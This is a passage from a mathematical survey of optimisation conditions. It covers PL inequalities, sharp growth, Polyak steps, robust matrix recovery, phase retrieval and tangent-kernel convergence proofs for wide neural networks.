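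The reverse direction is surprising because PL does not assume that the minimisers form a surface. The proof starts with the Hessian at a minimiser. If λ is one of its nonzero eigenvalues, moving a small distance t along the eigenvector raises the loss by about λt²/2 and gives a gradient of length about λt. The PL inequality then requires λ²t² ≥ μλt², so λ ≥ μ. Every eigenvalue at a minimiser is therefore either zero or at least μ. Since the Hessian is continuous, its eigenvalues vary continuously, so the number of positive ones, d, is the same at all nearby minimisers.

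At one minimiser, d eigenvectors have positive eigenvalues. The points where the gradient is orthogonal to all of them are the solutions of d equations, whose derivatives at the minimiser are linearly independent. By the implicit function theorem, the solutions near the minimiser form a smooth surface with d fewer dimensions than the parameter space.

All nearby minimisers lie on this surface, because their gradients are zero. Conversely, at a nearby point of the surface, the gradient has no component along those d eigenvectors. Close to S, the rest of the gradient is negligible compared with the whole, so the whole gradient must be zero, and PL makes the point a minimiser. The surface and the set of minimisers therefore coincide.

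Cooper's result implies that, after an arbitrarily small change to the labels, the loss of an overparameterised network with smooth activations has the Morse–Bott property at a typical interpolating solution. PL therefore holds in some neighbourhood of such a solution, but the theorem does not guarantee that the neighbourhood is large enough to contain a training run, or that μ is large enough for the convergence rate to be useful.

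Rebjock and Boumal also find that smoothness makes some slightly weaker conditions imply PL. These are the inequalities f(x) − f* ≤ τ‖∇f(x)‖^α from the previous section, where α = 2 is PL. If the Hessian is Lipschitz, any α above 3/2 implies PL near the minimiser. The function |x|³ satisfies the inequality in the boundary case α = 3/2 but does not satisfy PL.

### What happens when the minimisers cross

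Suppose the minimisers of a C² function form two perpendicular lines. The gradient is zero along both lines, so at the crossing the Hessian is zero in both directions. If PL held around the crossing, the Hessian at every other minimiser nearby would have an eigenvalue of at least μ, which would have to jump to zero at the crossing. The Hessian of a C² function is continuous, so this can't happen, and PL must fail around the crossing.

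The product model with a target of 0 has this problem. Its loss is ½u²v², which is zero on both axes. The squared gradient is still 2(u² + v²) times the loss, but this factor is zero at the origin, so PL fails there. PL holds near any other minimiser, with a constant that shrinks as the minimiser gets closer to the origin. With a target of 1, the solutions form a smooth hyperbola and the curvature across it is at least 2, so PL holds near every solution.

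Dividing by the factor that vanishes makes PL hold at the crossing too, but the function is no longer C². The result, apart from a constant, is

f(x, y) = x²y²/(x² + y²).

The squared gradient of f is 4(x⁶ + y⁶)/(x² + y²)³ times f. This factor is smallest on the diagonals x = ±y, where it equals 1, so PL holds on the whole plane with μ = ½. The minimisers still form a cross. The gradient is Lipschitz, but the curvature across each axis is 2 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 0.

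This example also shows why the table needs two rows for the implication from the error bound to PL. The function satisfies the error bound with constant 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, but PL only with constant ½. For a C² function, we could make the two constants as close as desired by shrinking the neighbourhood.

Without a continuous Hessian, quadratic growth need not imply PL, even arbitrarily close to a minimiser. Rebjock and Boumal's example is 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|). It is never below x², but it has infinitely many other local minima that accumulate at zero.

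### If PL holds everywhere

The Morse–Bott property describes the minimisers one neighbourhood at a time. A global PL inequality also restricts the set as a whole. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, prove that every infinitely differentiable function on Rⁿ that satisfies PL globally has the form

f(x) = f* + ‖φ(x)‖²,

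where φ maps Rⁿ to R^k and its Jacobian has rank k everywhere. The number k is n minus the dimension of S. Minimising such a function therefore amounts to solving k equations, φ(x) = 0, by least squares.

Liu and colleagues showed that a least-squares loss satisfies PL if the smallest eigenvalue of its tangent kernel stays above some positive number. The new theorem goes in the other direction, showing that every smooth, globally PL function on Rⁿ is a least-squares loss plus the constant f*.

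The proof follows gradient flow from each point x to the minimiser π(x) where it ends. PL limits the length of the path, so π is well defined and continuous. The flow therefore shrinks Rⁿ continuously onto S without moving the points of S. Since Rⁿ can be shrunk to a single point, S can be too, without leaving S. Such a set is called *contractible*, and it is in one piece with no holes.

The points that flow to a given minimiser form a k-dimensional surface. On this surface, f satisfies PL and has just one minimiser, so a smooth change of coordinates turns f into a sum of k squares. These surfaces fit together smoothly to fill Rⁿ, and combining their coordinates gives φ.

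By the theorem, the set of minimisers cannot be a circle, a sphere, a cylinder or even a knotted line in three-dimensional space. It also cannot consist of separate pieces, like the hyperbola uv = 1, however the loss behaves away from its minimisers.

A function can lack this structure even if all its stationary points are global minimisers. Boumal and colleagues give the example (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)², whose only stationary points are its two global minimisers, (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Since these points are separate, the function cannot satisfy PL globally.

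If S has the topology of Euclidean space, a smooth change of coordinates turns f into a convex quadratic on all of Rⁿ. This is always possible when S has at most two dimensions. In three or more dimensions, some contractible manifolds, such as the Whitehead manifold, do not have the topology of Euclidean space. Any of these can be the set of minimisers of a smooth, globally PL function.

The hidden quadratic has limited practical value. Constructing the coordinates requires knowing where gradient flow ends, which is the problem to be solved. The path of gradient descent also depends on the coordinates, so a well-conditioned quadratic in the new coordinates doesn't mean fast convergence in the original ones.

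### Is PL "essentially" strong convexity?

A closed, bounded, contractible surface without an edge can only be a single point. So if a smooth, globally PL function has a bounded set of minimisers, it has exactly one minimiser. Ben Nejma (2025) proves this for C² functions in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, and Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had proved it earlier in a blog post. By the Morse–Bott property, all the curvatures at this minimiser are positive, so the function is strongly convex on some set {f ≤ a} around it.

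All of the assumptions matter:

- **A continuous Hessian.** Half the squared distance from x to the interval [0, 1] satisfies PL with μ = 1, and its minimisers are the whole interval. The second derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at each end.
- **PL everywhere.** The squared distance to a circle satisfies PL near the circle, and one can smooth it inside without changing it there. The minimisers form a bounded set that is not a point. But no continuous map sends the whole plane onto the circle while keeping the circle fixed, so PL must fail somewhere inside.
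- **A bounded set of minimisers.** For any C² function g, the function (y − g(x))² satisfies PL, and its minimisers are the entire graph of g.

The last example is the clearest objection to the title of Ben Nejma's paper. The squared gradient norm of (y − g(x))² is 4(1 + g′(x)²) times the function, so PL holds everywhere with μ at least 2. With g(x) = x², the minimisers form a parabola, and the function is not convex near any of them, for the same reason as with the hyperbola uv = 1.

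Ben Nejma explains that "essentially" refers to topology, not optimisation. If a globally PL function has one minimiser, its sets {f ≤ a} have the same topology as those of a strongly convex function. But the function need not be strongly convex away from the minimiser. For example, x² + 3sin²x is globally PL and has one minimiser, but it is not strongly convex everywhere.

For overparameterised models, whose solutions usually come in continuous families, the theorem is more useful for showing when PL cannot hold globally. Suppose training adds a penalty on large weights, which keeps the set of minimisers bounded. If a minimiser has two hidden units in the same layer with different weights, swapping them gives a second minimiser. A C² loss with such a minimiser therefore cannot satisfy PL everywhere.

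### When the constant depends on the height of the loss

Some losses have a single minimum and no other stationary points, but still fail the global PL inequality because the gradient stays bounded as the loss grows. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, takes an example from control theory. A controller pushes a state back towards zero with strength k > 0, and the cost adds up the squared state and the squared effort over time. Starting from a state of 1, the total is

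f(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k),

with a minimum of 1 at k = 1. Small k leaves the state away from zero for too long, and large k wastes effort. The slope is ½(1 − 1/k²), which approaches ½ for large k, while the loss grows without limit. The ratio f′(k)²/(2(f(k) − 1)), which μ must not exceed, works out to (k + 1)²/(4k³). It is 1 at the minimum, about 0.03 at k = 10 and about 0.0026 at k = 100. No positive μ works for all k.

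Gradient descent does not need one. With a suitable step size the loss never increases, so only points with a loss no higher than the starting value matter, and on those the ratio has a positive minimum. Sontag places this property in a hierarchy of conditions, where h = f(x) − f* is the excess loss:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Global PL | ‖∇f‖² ≥ ch everywhere, for one c > 0 |
| Saturated PL | ‖∇f‖² ≥ ah/(b + h) everywhere, for some a, b > 0 |
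| Semiglobal PL | For every height ρ there is a c > 0 such that ‖∇f‖² ≥ ch wherever h ≤ ρ |
| Local PL | The same, but only for some height ρ > 0 |

Each condition implies the ones below it. The control example satisfies the saturated version with a = b = ¼. This version allows the gradient to level off far above the minimum and behaves like ordinary PL close to it. Accordingly, gradient flow from k = 10 or 15 lowers the loss at a nearly constant rate of about ¼ per unit of time and switches to exponential decay only near the end.

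Sontag proves that the structural results of Boumal and colleagues need only the semiglobal condition. Under it, the function is still f* plus a sum of squares, the minimisers form a smooth contractible surface, and the set of minimisers, if bounded, is a single point. Quadratic growth is guaranteed only near the minimisers. In the control example, the loss grows only like k/2 for large k.

Two parts of the semiglobal condition are essential. At each positive value of the excess loss, the gradient must stay bounded away from zero, even across points that are very far apart. Near the minimum value, the gradient must also be at least proportional to the square root of the excess loss. The function f(x) = e^(−x) meets the first requirement but not the second, because |f′(x)| = f(x), which is much smaller than the square root of f(x) when f(x) is near zero. Gradient flow on f moves to the right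 forever, and f has no minimiser.

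## What is sharp growth, and where has it been proved?

Sharp growth, f(x) − f* ≥ μ·dist(x, S), requires the loss to rise at least linearly with distance from the set of minimisers S, so its slope cannot fade to zero there as it can under the PL inequality and related conditions. Most losses used to train networks do not satisfy sharp growth, but researchers have proved that it holds for all parameter values in some problems with random measurements.

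Boris Polyak studied sharp minima in the 1970s, for functions with a single minimiser. James Burke and Michael Ferris later developed the theory for whole sets of minimisers, which they called *weak sharp minima*, as Dwork, Tsao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bounds on the Distance of Subgradient Trajectories to the Optimal Set*. *Hölder growth* generalises the condition by raising the distance to a power:

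f(x) − f* ≥ μ·dist(x, S)^p, with p ≥ 1.

Sharp growth is the case p = 1, and quadratic growth is the case p = 2 apart from a factor of ½. Close to the minimisers, a larger p makes the condition weaker. At distance 0.01, the loss must be at least 0.01μ above its minimum if p = 1, but only 0.0001μ above it if p = 2.

A differentiable loss cannot have sharp growth at a minimum in the interior of its domain, because the gradient is zero there. The bowl 50x² in the first section is an example. At a minimum on the edge of the domain, the gradient can be nonzero, so sharp growth is possible. For instance, the function f(x) = x on the interval [0, 1] has its minimum at 0 and slope 1 everywhere. Without constraints, the loss needs a kink at its minimisers, as |x| has at 0. Measuring errors by their absolute values instead of their squares can produce one.

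### Descent on a function with kinks

A function has no gradient at a kink, so descent methods use a *subgradient* instead. A subgradient of f at x is a vector v for which f(x) + ⟨v, y − x⟩ is at most f(y) for y near x, up to an error that vanishes faster than the distance from x to y. Where f is differentiable, the gradient is the only subgradient. The subgradients of |x| at x = 0 are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A point is stationary if zero is a subgradient there.

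A fixed step size works badly here because the slope does not shrink near the minimum. On |x|, a run that starts at 0.05 with step size 0.1 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. For a convex function whose subgradients have length at most G, Dwork and colleagues prove that a fixed step size α eventually brings the excess loss below αG²/2 + ε for any ε > 0. In this example αG²/2 is 0.05, which equals the excess loss at both points.

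The *Polyak step* adapts to the remaining excess loss:

x_next = x − ((f(x) − f*)/‖v‖²)·v.

In one dimension, this rule moves to the point where the tangent line reaches height f*. On |x|, it reaches the minimum in one step. The rule requires knowing f*, which is realistic when an exact fit exists, because f* is then zero.

The step can fail on a nonconvex function, so the theory limits how nonconvex f may be. A function is *weakly convex* with constant ρ if adding (ρ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex. Every subgradient v at x then satisfies

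f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨v, y − x⟩ − (ρ/2)‖y − x‖² for all y.

Many losses are weakly convex. If c is a smooth map with constant β, and h is convex and changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, then h(c(x)) is weakly convex with ρ = ℓβ.

Sharp growth and weak convexity together imply that a stationary point that is not a minimiser cannot be too close to one. Suppose x is stationary, at distance d > 0 from its nearest minimiser. Putting v = 0 and that minimiser into the weak convexity inequality gives f(x) − f* ≤ ρd²/2. Sharp growth gives f(x) − f* ≥ μd, so d must be at least 2μ/ρ.

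Davis and colleagues prove that the Polyak step converges linearly from anywhere inside a narrower tube around the solutions. Let x̄ be the minimiser nearest to x, and let h = f(x) − f*. Expanding the square gives

‖x_next − x̄‖² = d² + (2h/‖v‖²)⟨v, x̄ − x⟩ + h²/‖v‖².

By weak convexity the inner product is at most −h + ρd²/2, so

‖x_next − x̄‖² ≤ d² − (h/‖v‖²)(h − ρd²).

Since h ≥ μd, the last bracket is positive whenever d < μ/ρ. If the run starts within γμ/ρ of the solutions for some γ < 1, the bracket is at least (1 − γ)μd, and therefore

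dist(x_next, S)² ≤ (1 − (1 − γ)μ²/G²)·dist(x, S)²,

where G is now the largest subgradient length within μ/ρ of S. The ratio G/μ acts as a condition number. The constant ρ matters mainly for where the run may start.

Sharp growth also helps methods that use one example at a time. *Incremental Methods for Weakly Convex Optimization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a method cycles through the examples and shrinks the step size geometrically, its distance to the solutions falls at a linear rate from a good enough starting point. This holds even without interpolation, that is, when the examples cannot all be fitted exactly. In that case, SGD with shrinking steps generally converges only at a rate of 1/k under the PL inequality.

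### The example |x² − 1|

The function f(x) = |x² − 1| has minimisers 1 and −1. The distance from x to the nearer minimiser is ||x| − 1|, and f(x) is that distance multiplied by |x| + 1. The multiplier is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1, so f has sharp growth with μ = 1. The second derivative is −2 between the minimisers, and adding x² makes the function convex, so f is weakly convex with ρ = 2.

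The point x = 0, at the top of the hump between the minimisers, is a stray stationary point. Its distance from each minimiser is 1, which equals 2μ/ρ, so the bound on stray stationary points cannot be improved in general.

The convergence theorem covers starting points closer than μ/ρ = ½ to a minimiser, such as x = 1.4. The loss there is 0.96 and the slope is 2.8, so the first Polyak step moves x by 0.96/2.8 ≈ 0.343, to about 1.057. The second moves it to about 1.0015. The two steps reduce the distance to the minimiser from 0.4 to about 0.0015, while the theorem, with G = 3 and γ about 0.8, guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per step.

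The run converges faster than linearly because the tangent line approximates the function increasingly well on one side of the kink. The Polyak step here is the ancient method for computing square roots, which replaces x with the average of x and 1/x. In higher dimensions, the *prox-linear* method gets a similar speedup. It keeps the outer function h, replaces the inner map c with its linear approximation, and solves the resulting convex problem with a penalty on long steps. Charisopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Low-rank matrix recovery with composite optimization*, note that it converges quadratically when started within μ/ρ of a solution, but each step takes more computation.

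The Polyak step can move x farther from the solutions even in a region with no stationary points. From x = 0.1, the first step overshoots to 5.05, more than quadrupling the distance from the solutions, though this run later recovers. On the inner side, the first step brings x closer only if x starts above ⅓, at a distance of less than ⅔.

### A proof for all parameters in matrix recovery

In *low-rank matrix recovery*, the unknown is an n × n matrix X* of low rank r, observed through m linear measurements. In the symmetric positive semidefinite case, X* = U*U*ᵀ for some n × r matrix U*. The i-th measurement is ⟨A_i, X*⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of X* and a known matrix A_i. A fraction p of the recorded values y_i are *outliers*, with errors of any size. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Robust Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*, minimise the average absolute error,

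f(U) = (1/m) Σ |⟨A_i, UUᵀ⟩ − y_i|.

If all the matrices are 1 × 1, with A_i = X* = 1 and no outliers, the loss is |u² − 1|. Squared errors would let outliers pull the minimisers away from the true solution.

The proof uses a *restricted isometry property*. The measurements must register every low-rank matrix W at roughly its true size ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

(c − δ)‖W‖_F ≤ (1/m) Σ |⟨A_i, W⟩| ≤ (c + δ)‖W‖_F for all W of rank at most 2r.

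If the entries of A_i are independent standard Gaussians, each ⟨A_i, W⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖W‖_F. Its average absolute value is √(2/π)‖W‖_F ≈ 0.80‖W‖_F, so c = √(2/π). For any fixed δ, the property holds with high probability once m exceeds a constant multiple of nr, which is about the number of unknowns in a rank-r matrix.

Now let W = UUᵀ − X*, whose rank is at most 2r. Replacing U* by U raises the error on each clean measurement from zero to |⟨A_i, W⟩|. On an outlier the error may fall, but by the triangle inequality it falls by at most |⟨A_i, W⟩|. So f(U) − f(U*) is at least the clean measurements' sum of |⟨A_i, W⟩| minus the outliers' sum, all divided by m. This equals twice the clean sum minus the total sum, again divided by m. With the isometry property for the clean measurements and for the full set,

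f(U) − f(U*) ≥ [2(1 − p)(c − δ) − (c + δ)]·‖UUᵀ − X*‖_F.

A standard matrix inequality then bounds ‖UUᵀ − X*‖_F from below by 0.91·σ_r(U*) times the distance from U to the solutions, where σ_r(U*) is the smallest singular value of U*. The solutions are U* and its products with r × r orthogonal matrices. The result is sharp growth for every U, with

μ = 0.91·σ_r(U*)·[2(1 − p)(c − δ) − (c + δ)].

Li and colleagues write σ_r(X*) instead of σ_r(U*), which cannot be right. Doubling U* quadruples the losses and doubles the distances, so μ must double, as σ_r(U*) does, whereas σ_r(X*) quadruples.

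For small δ the square bracket is close to (1 − 2p)c, so the proof tolerates almost half the measurements being wrong. Weak convexity follows from the upper half of the isometry property. Changing U by Δ changes UUᵀ by a linear part plus ΔΔᵀ, and the latter can affect the loss by at most (c + δ)‖Δ‖_F². This gives ρ = 2(c + δ), whatever the fraction of outliers. For δ = 0.05 and σ_r(U*) = 1, the formulas give these values:

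| Fraction of outliers | μ | Tube radius μ/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.045 | 0.027 |

The guarantee disappears when the share of outliers reaches about 43%. Outliers therefore slow the guaranteed convergence and shrink the region from which it applies. They also make f* unknown, since the loss at the true solution is the average size of the errors. Li and colleagues replace the Polyak step with geometrically shrinking steps. These steps converge from any starting point within 2μ/ρ of a solution, although the guaranteed rate becomes very slow near that limit.

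Sharp growth here also implies that every global minimiser recovers X* exactly, and Charisopoulos and colleagues interpret it as a strong form of statistical identifiability. They extend the approach to other random measurements, including those used in phase retrieval and blind deconvolution (separating two signals that have been blended together). For fixed isometry constants, the condition number G/μ depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of X*, not on the dimension n. In their matrix-sensing experiments, recovery remained perfect with almost half the measurements corrupted.

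The isometry property fails in matrix completion, which fills in a matrix's missing entries, but Charisopoulos and colleagues still obtain sharp growth with high probability from other results. For one formulation of robust principal component analysis, which separates a low-rank matrix from sparse errors, they prove sharp growth only for rank 1 and conjecture it for higher ranks.

### The smooth counterpart in phase retrieval

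Light detectors record intensity but not phase. *Phase retrieval* means recovering a complex vector x with n entries from m intensities y_i = |⟨a_i, x⟩|², where the vectors a_i are known. Measuring the misfit by absolute errors gives a many-variable version of |x² − 1|. *The nonsmooth landscape of phase retrieval* (2017) uses sharp growth and weak convexity to show that there are no other stationary points near the solutions, though some may exist farther away. In experiments by Davis and colleagues on this problem and a matrix version, the Polyak step converged linearly in all runs but two, which had too few measurements.

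Candès, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2014), in *Phase Retrieval via Wirtinger Flow*, instead use squared errors,

f(z) = (1/2m) Σ (|⟨a_i, z⟩|² − y_i)²,

so sharp growth is impossible. Multiplying x by any complex number of size 1 leaves the intensities unchanged, and the solutions therefore form a circle. With p(z) the solution nearest to z, the *regularity condition* is

Re⟨∇f(z), z − p(z)⟩ ≥ (1/α)·dist(z, S)² + (1/β)‖∇f(z)‖²

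for all z within some distance ε of the circle. The first term on the right gives the restricted secant inequality with constant 1/α. The second limits the size of the gradient, a job that smoothness does elsewhere. After a step of size η, the squared distance to p(z) is

dist(z, S)² − 2η·Re⟨∇f(z), z − p(z)⟩ + η²‖∇f(z)‖².

If η ≤ 2/β, the condition makes this at most (1 − 2η/α)·dist(z, S)². Each step thus reduces the distance from z to S by at least a fixed factor, and the run cannot leave the region.

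Candès and colleagues prove the condition for Gaussian vectors a_i. At any point chosen in advance, the average over infinitely many measurements is easy to calculate and satisfies the condition with a margin. With m measurements, the chance of deviating from this average enough to break the condition at that point is exponentially small in m. But gradient descent reuses the same measurements at every step, so its later positions depend on them, and the condition has to hold at all nearby points at once.

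A *net* reduces these infinitely many points to finitely many. The main part of the proof shows that a certain average is at least ⅝ for every direction away from the solution and every distance up to ⅛ (taking x to have length 1). It has these steps:

1. For one direction and one distance, the average is at least 13/16, except with probability at most e^(−3γm), where γ = 1/1260. The terms of the average are never negative, which makes unusually low values very rare.
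2. The net is a finite set of directions such that every direction is within 1/(6000n²) of one of them. It needs at most (1 + 12000n²)^(2n) members.
3. The chance that the bound fails anywhere on the net is at most the number of members times e^(−3γm). The logarithm of that number grows like n log n, so m only has to be a large enough multiple of n log n for the total to be tiny.
4. Between a direction and its nearest net member, the average changes by at most 1/16. It is therefore at least ¾ in every direction.
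5. A similar net over distances extends the bound to all distances up to ⅛, with ⅝ as the final value.

The condition then holds with α = 8 throughout the region, but β is about 3n + 550, so the permitted step size shrinks like 1/n and the bound on the number of steps grows like n. Within a distance of 1/(8√n) of a solution, β = 550 is enough. *A Deterministic Theory for Exact Non-Convex Phase Retrieval* (2020) derives the regularity condition from a restricted isometry property over rank-2 matrices, much as in the proof of sharp growth. This separates the geometric part of the argument from the probabilistic part.

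### Why the proofs do not carry over to networks

These arguments depend on knowing how the measurements behave. Gaussian measurements are equally sensitive to errors in every direction, which gives the lower bound. A network's training data have no such known distribution. The model is also more complicated than UUᵀ, and with ReLU units even weak convexity can fail. For example, the loss |1 − max(w, 0)| has a downward kink at w = 0 that no added quadratic can make convex, and every w < 0 is a stationary point.

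The proofs also need a starting point near the solution. For phase retrieval, the matrix (1/m) Σ y_i a_i a_i* (where a_i* is the conjugate transpose of a_i) has an average of xx* plus the identity if x has length 1. Its top eigenvector therefore approximates x, and Candès and colleagues show that scaling it suitably gives a point within the required ⅛ with high probability. Li and colleagues describe a similar start for matrix recovery that first discards suspiciously large measurements, but it tolerates fewer outliers than the sharp growth proof does. Neural networks usually start from random weights, and no comparable calculation gives an approximate solution for them. Li and colleagues found that random starts also worked in their matrix experiments, but they leave the explanation to future work.

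Sharp growth is lost when U has more columns than the rank of X*, because the constant μ contains σ_r(U*), which is then zero. Suppose an extra column has length t and is orthogonal to the columns of X*. U is then at distance t from the solutions, but the column changes UUᵀ by only t², so growth in that direction is quadratic instead of sharp. *Preconditioned subgradient method for composite optimization* (Díaz, Jiang and Labassi, 2025) explains that subgradient methods slow to a sublinear rate in this case. Its method restores linear convergence by rescaling each step with the derivatives of the map from U to UUᵀ, plus a damping term that keeps the rescaling well defined.

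## How is a condition proved at one parameter and extended to nearby ones?

Proofs for networks can't rely on measurements of a known distribution, so they usually start from the tangent kernel at the initial parameters. If its smallest eigenvalue is positive, the PL inequality holds at that point. The kernel changes gradually as the parameters move, so the inequality also holds in a ball around the starting point. If the ball is large enough, gradient descent finds a zero-loss solution without leaving it.

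### From the tangent kernel to the PL inequality

Let r(w) be the *residual*, the vector of differences between the model's n training outputs and their targets. The squared loss is f(w) = ½‖r‖², and by the chain rule its gradient is Jᵀr. Therefore

‖∇f(w)‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λ_min(JJᵀ)·‖r‖² = 2λ_min(JJᵀ)·f(w).

This is the PL inequality with f* = 0 and μ = λ_min(JJᵀ). When there are at least as many parameters as examples, μ is the square of σ_min(J), the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. If the loss is an average over examples, the same calculation works with JJᵀ/n. Liu and colleagues omit the factor 2 from their version of the condition, so their constants are not directly comparable with these.

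Where the smallest eigenvalue is positive, the gradient is zero only if the residual is zero. Every stationary point in a region with a positive lower bound on this eigenvalue is therefore an exact fit. If two training examples have the same input, J has two identical rows and the eigenvalue is zero; if the inputs are nearly identical, it is very small. Every theorem of this type therefore needs some assumption that the inputs differ.

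The smallest eigenvalue is a lower bound on the ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2f), but it can greatly understate how steep the loss is. The ratio is an average of all the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared residual along each eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, and 99% of the squared residual lies along the first eigenvector, the ratio is about 99 while the bound is 0.01. Gradient descent shrinks the residual along the first eigenvector much faster, so the ratio falls towards the bound during training.

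The gradient formula holds only for squared loss. For another loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces r, and the argument still works if the loss satisfies a PL inequality as a function of the outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does not satisfy one globally because it approaches its minimum only as the outputs grow without limit.

### Extending the inequality to a ball

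The extension has four steps:

1. Find a lower bound σ₀ > 0 on the smallest singular value of J at the starting point w₀.
2. Find a constant L_J such that J changes by at most L_J times the distance moved, as measured by the largest singular value of the change.
3. Apply *Weyl's inequality*, which implies that changing a matrix by E changes its smallest singular value by at most the largest singular value of E. At distance d from w₀, the smallest singular value of J is therefore at least σ₀ − L_J·d. It stays above a chosen level α up to the distance (σ₀ − α)/L_J, and the PL inequality holds in that ball with μ = α².
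4. Show that the path of gradient descent is too short to leave the ball.

For gradient flow, the path-length bound gives a length of at most ‖r(w₀)‖/α. For gradient descent with a fixed step size, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, prove a bound four times as large. Their proof shows that

(α/4)·‖w − w₀‖ + ‖r(w)‖

never exceeds the initial residual. Each unit of distance from the start must therefore come with a reduction of at least α/4 in the residual. The residual cannot fall below zero, so gradient descent can never get farther than 4‖r(w₀)‖/α from its starting point.

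The remaining choice is α. A high value shortens the path but shrinks the ball. The best compromise is α = σ₀/2, and the criterion becomes

‖r(w₀)‖ ≤ α²/(4L_J).

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) uses this form. Suppose that the Jacobian's smallest singular value is 2 at the start and its Lipschitz constant is 0.1. Then α = 1, and the smallest singular value stays at or above 1 within a distance of 10 from the start. With an initial residual of 2, gradient descent needs a ball of radius 8, so the criterion guarantees convergence to zero loss. With an initial residual of 3, it needs a radius of 12, so the criterion is not met. The cutoff is an initial residual of 2.5, which needs a radius of exactly 10.

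Failing the test does not mean that training fails. The required radius of 4‖r(w₀)‖/α allows for larger steps, and the 2018 paper also proves that sufficiently small steps reduce it to nearly ‖r(w₀)‖/α. With a residual of 3, the reduced radius is about 3, well within the permitted 10. In the limit of gradient flow, any initial residual below 10 passes.

The radius cannot be much smaller. If the largest singular value of J is at most β in the region, the residual can fall by at most β per unit of distance, so no solution in the region is closer than ‖r(w₀)‖/β. In some linear problems, the nearest solution is exactly ‖r(w₀)‖/α away. Adding training examples makes the criterion harder to meet, because the residual typically grows like √n and the smallest singular value cannot increase.

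### Why the last step is not circular

The first three steps establish the PL inequality at every point of the ball, whether or not gradient descent ever goes there, so the fourth step is not circular when it uses the inequality to prove that the path stays in the ball. For gradient flow, this follows from the path-length bound, as before. To reach the boundary, the flow would have to travel at least the radius R, but the bound keeps its path shorter than R while it is inside the ball.

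Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, so a step could in principle land outside the ball. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, rules this out by induction. The inductive hypothesis is that the first k points, including the start, are in the ball. The step size is small enough that the next point is at most R farther out, so it lies in the ball of radius 2R, where the second derivatives are bounded. This bound implies that every step so far, including the new one, lowered the loss by nearly as much as gradient flow would have. The path-length calculation then applies to all these steps and shows that their total length is less than R. The new point is therefore also in the original ball, which completes the induction.

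### How width supplies both ingredients

A wide network can pass the test because widening it makes the Jacobian change more slowly while the smallest singular value at the start stays about the same. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi work this out for a network with one hidden layer of k units and inputs of length 1. They fix the output weights at ±‖y‖/√(kn), half positive and half negative, where y is the vector of targets. Training changes only the hidden weights, which start as independent standard Gaussians.

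For inputs x_i and x_j, the corresponding entry of JJᵀ is

(‖y‖²/n)·⟨x_i, x_j⟩·(average over units of φ′(⟨w, x_i⟩)φ′(⟨w, x_j⟩)),

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and w is a unit's weight vector. The average runs over k independent random units, so for large k it is close to its expected value. The smallest eigenvalue therefore approaches a limit that depends on the data and the activation function, not on k. It is positive if the inputs are different enough.

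The Jacobian's Lipschitz constant, by contrast, is proportional to the size of a single output weight, so it falls like 1/√k, and the largest residual that the criterion permits grows like √k. The initial residual stays within a constant multiple of ‖y‖ because the output weights have opposite signs and largely cancel, so a wide enough network satisfies the criterion. In the numerical example, quadrupling the width would halve L_J to 0.05 and double the permitted radius to 20, and the residual of 3 would then satisfy the criterion.

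Liu and colleagues make the same argument for deep networks. If the output layer is linear, the second derivatives of the outputs are of order 1/√k throughout a ball around a random starting point, ignoring logarithmic factors. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel therefore changes by at most that order within the ball. A nonlinear output layer usually makes the second derivatives large, so they treat the network as a linear-output network followed by a transformation of each output. They show that the PL inequality still holds if the transformation is well behaved.

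The width the proofs need depends on the activation function and the data. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, with n between d and a multiple of d², the 2019 theorem requires kd to be at least of order n² for smooth activations. The table compares this requirement with others. Its right-hand column uses the size of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. These figures only indicate the scale, because they ignore constants and real images are not uniform on a sphere.

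| Result | Hidden units per layer | For n = 50,000, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier proof, ReLU | n⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Earlier proof, smooth activation | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2019 proof, ReLU | n⁴/d³ | 220 million |
| 2019 proof, smooth activation | n²/d | 810,000 |
| Small experiments | n/d | 17 |

In experiments, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained networks on 100 or 200 random inputs with random targets. Gradient descent usually fitted the targets once the number of weights, kd, slightly exceeded the number of inputs, n. A simple baseline is to keep the hidden weights at their random values and train only the output weights. Training is then a linear least-squares problem, and about n hidden units are enough for an exact fit, up to logarithmic factors.

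The gap between proofs and practice has narrowed but not closed. In September 2026, Chatterjee still described much of the literature as requiring width to grow at least linearly with n, and often polynomially.

### A criterion that does not need width

Chatterjee's own criterion applies to any nonnegative, twice continuously differentiable loss. If the PL inequality with f* = 0 holds with constant μ in a ball of radius R around w₀, the requirement is

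2f(w₀) < μR².

This is the earlier gradient-flow condition that the path-length bound be less than R. Chatterjee proves that, under it, gradient descent with small enough steps also converges at a linear rate to a zero-loss solution in the ball. The criterion does not involve Jacobians, so μ can be derived in any way.

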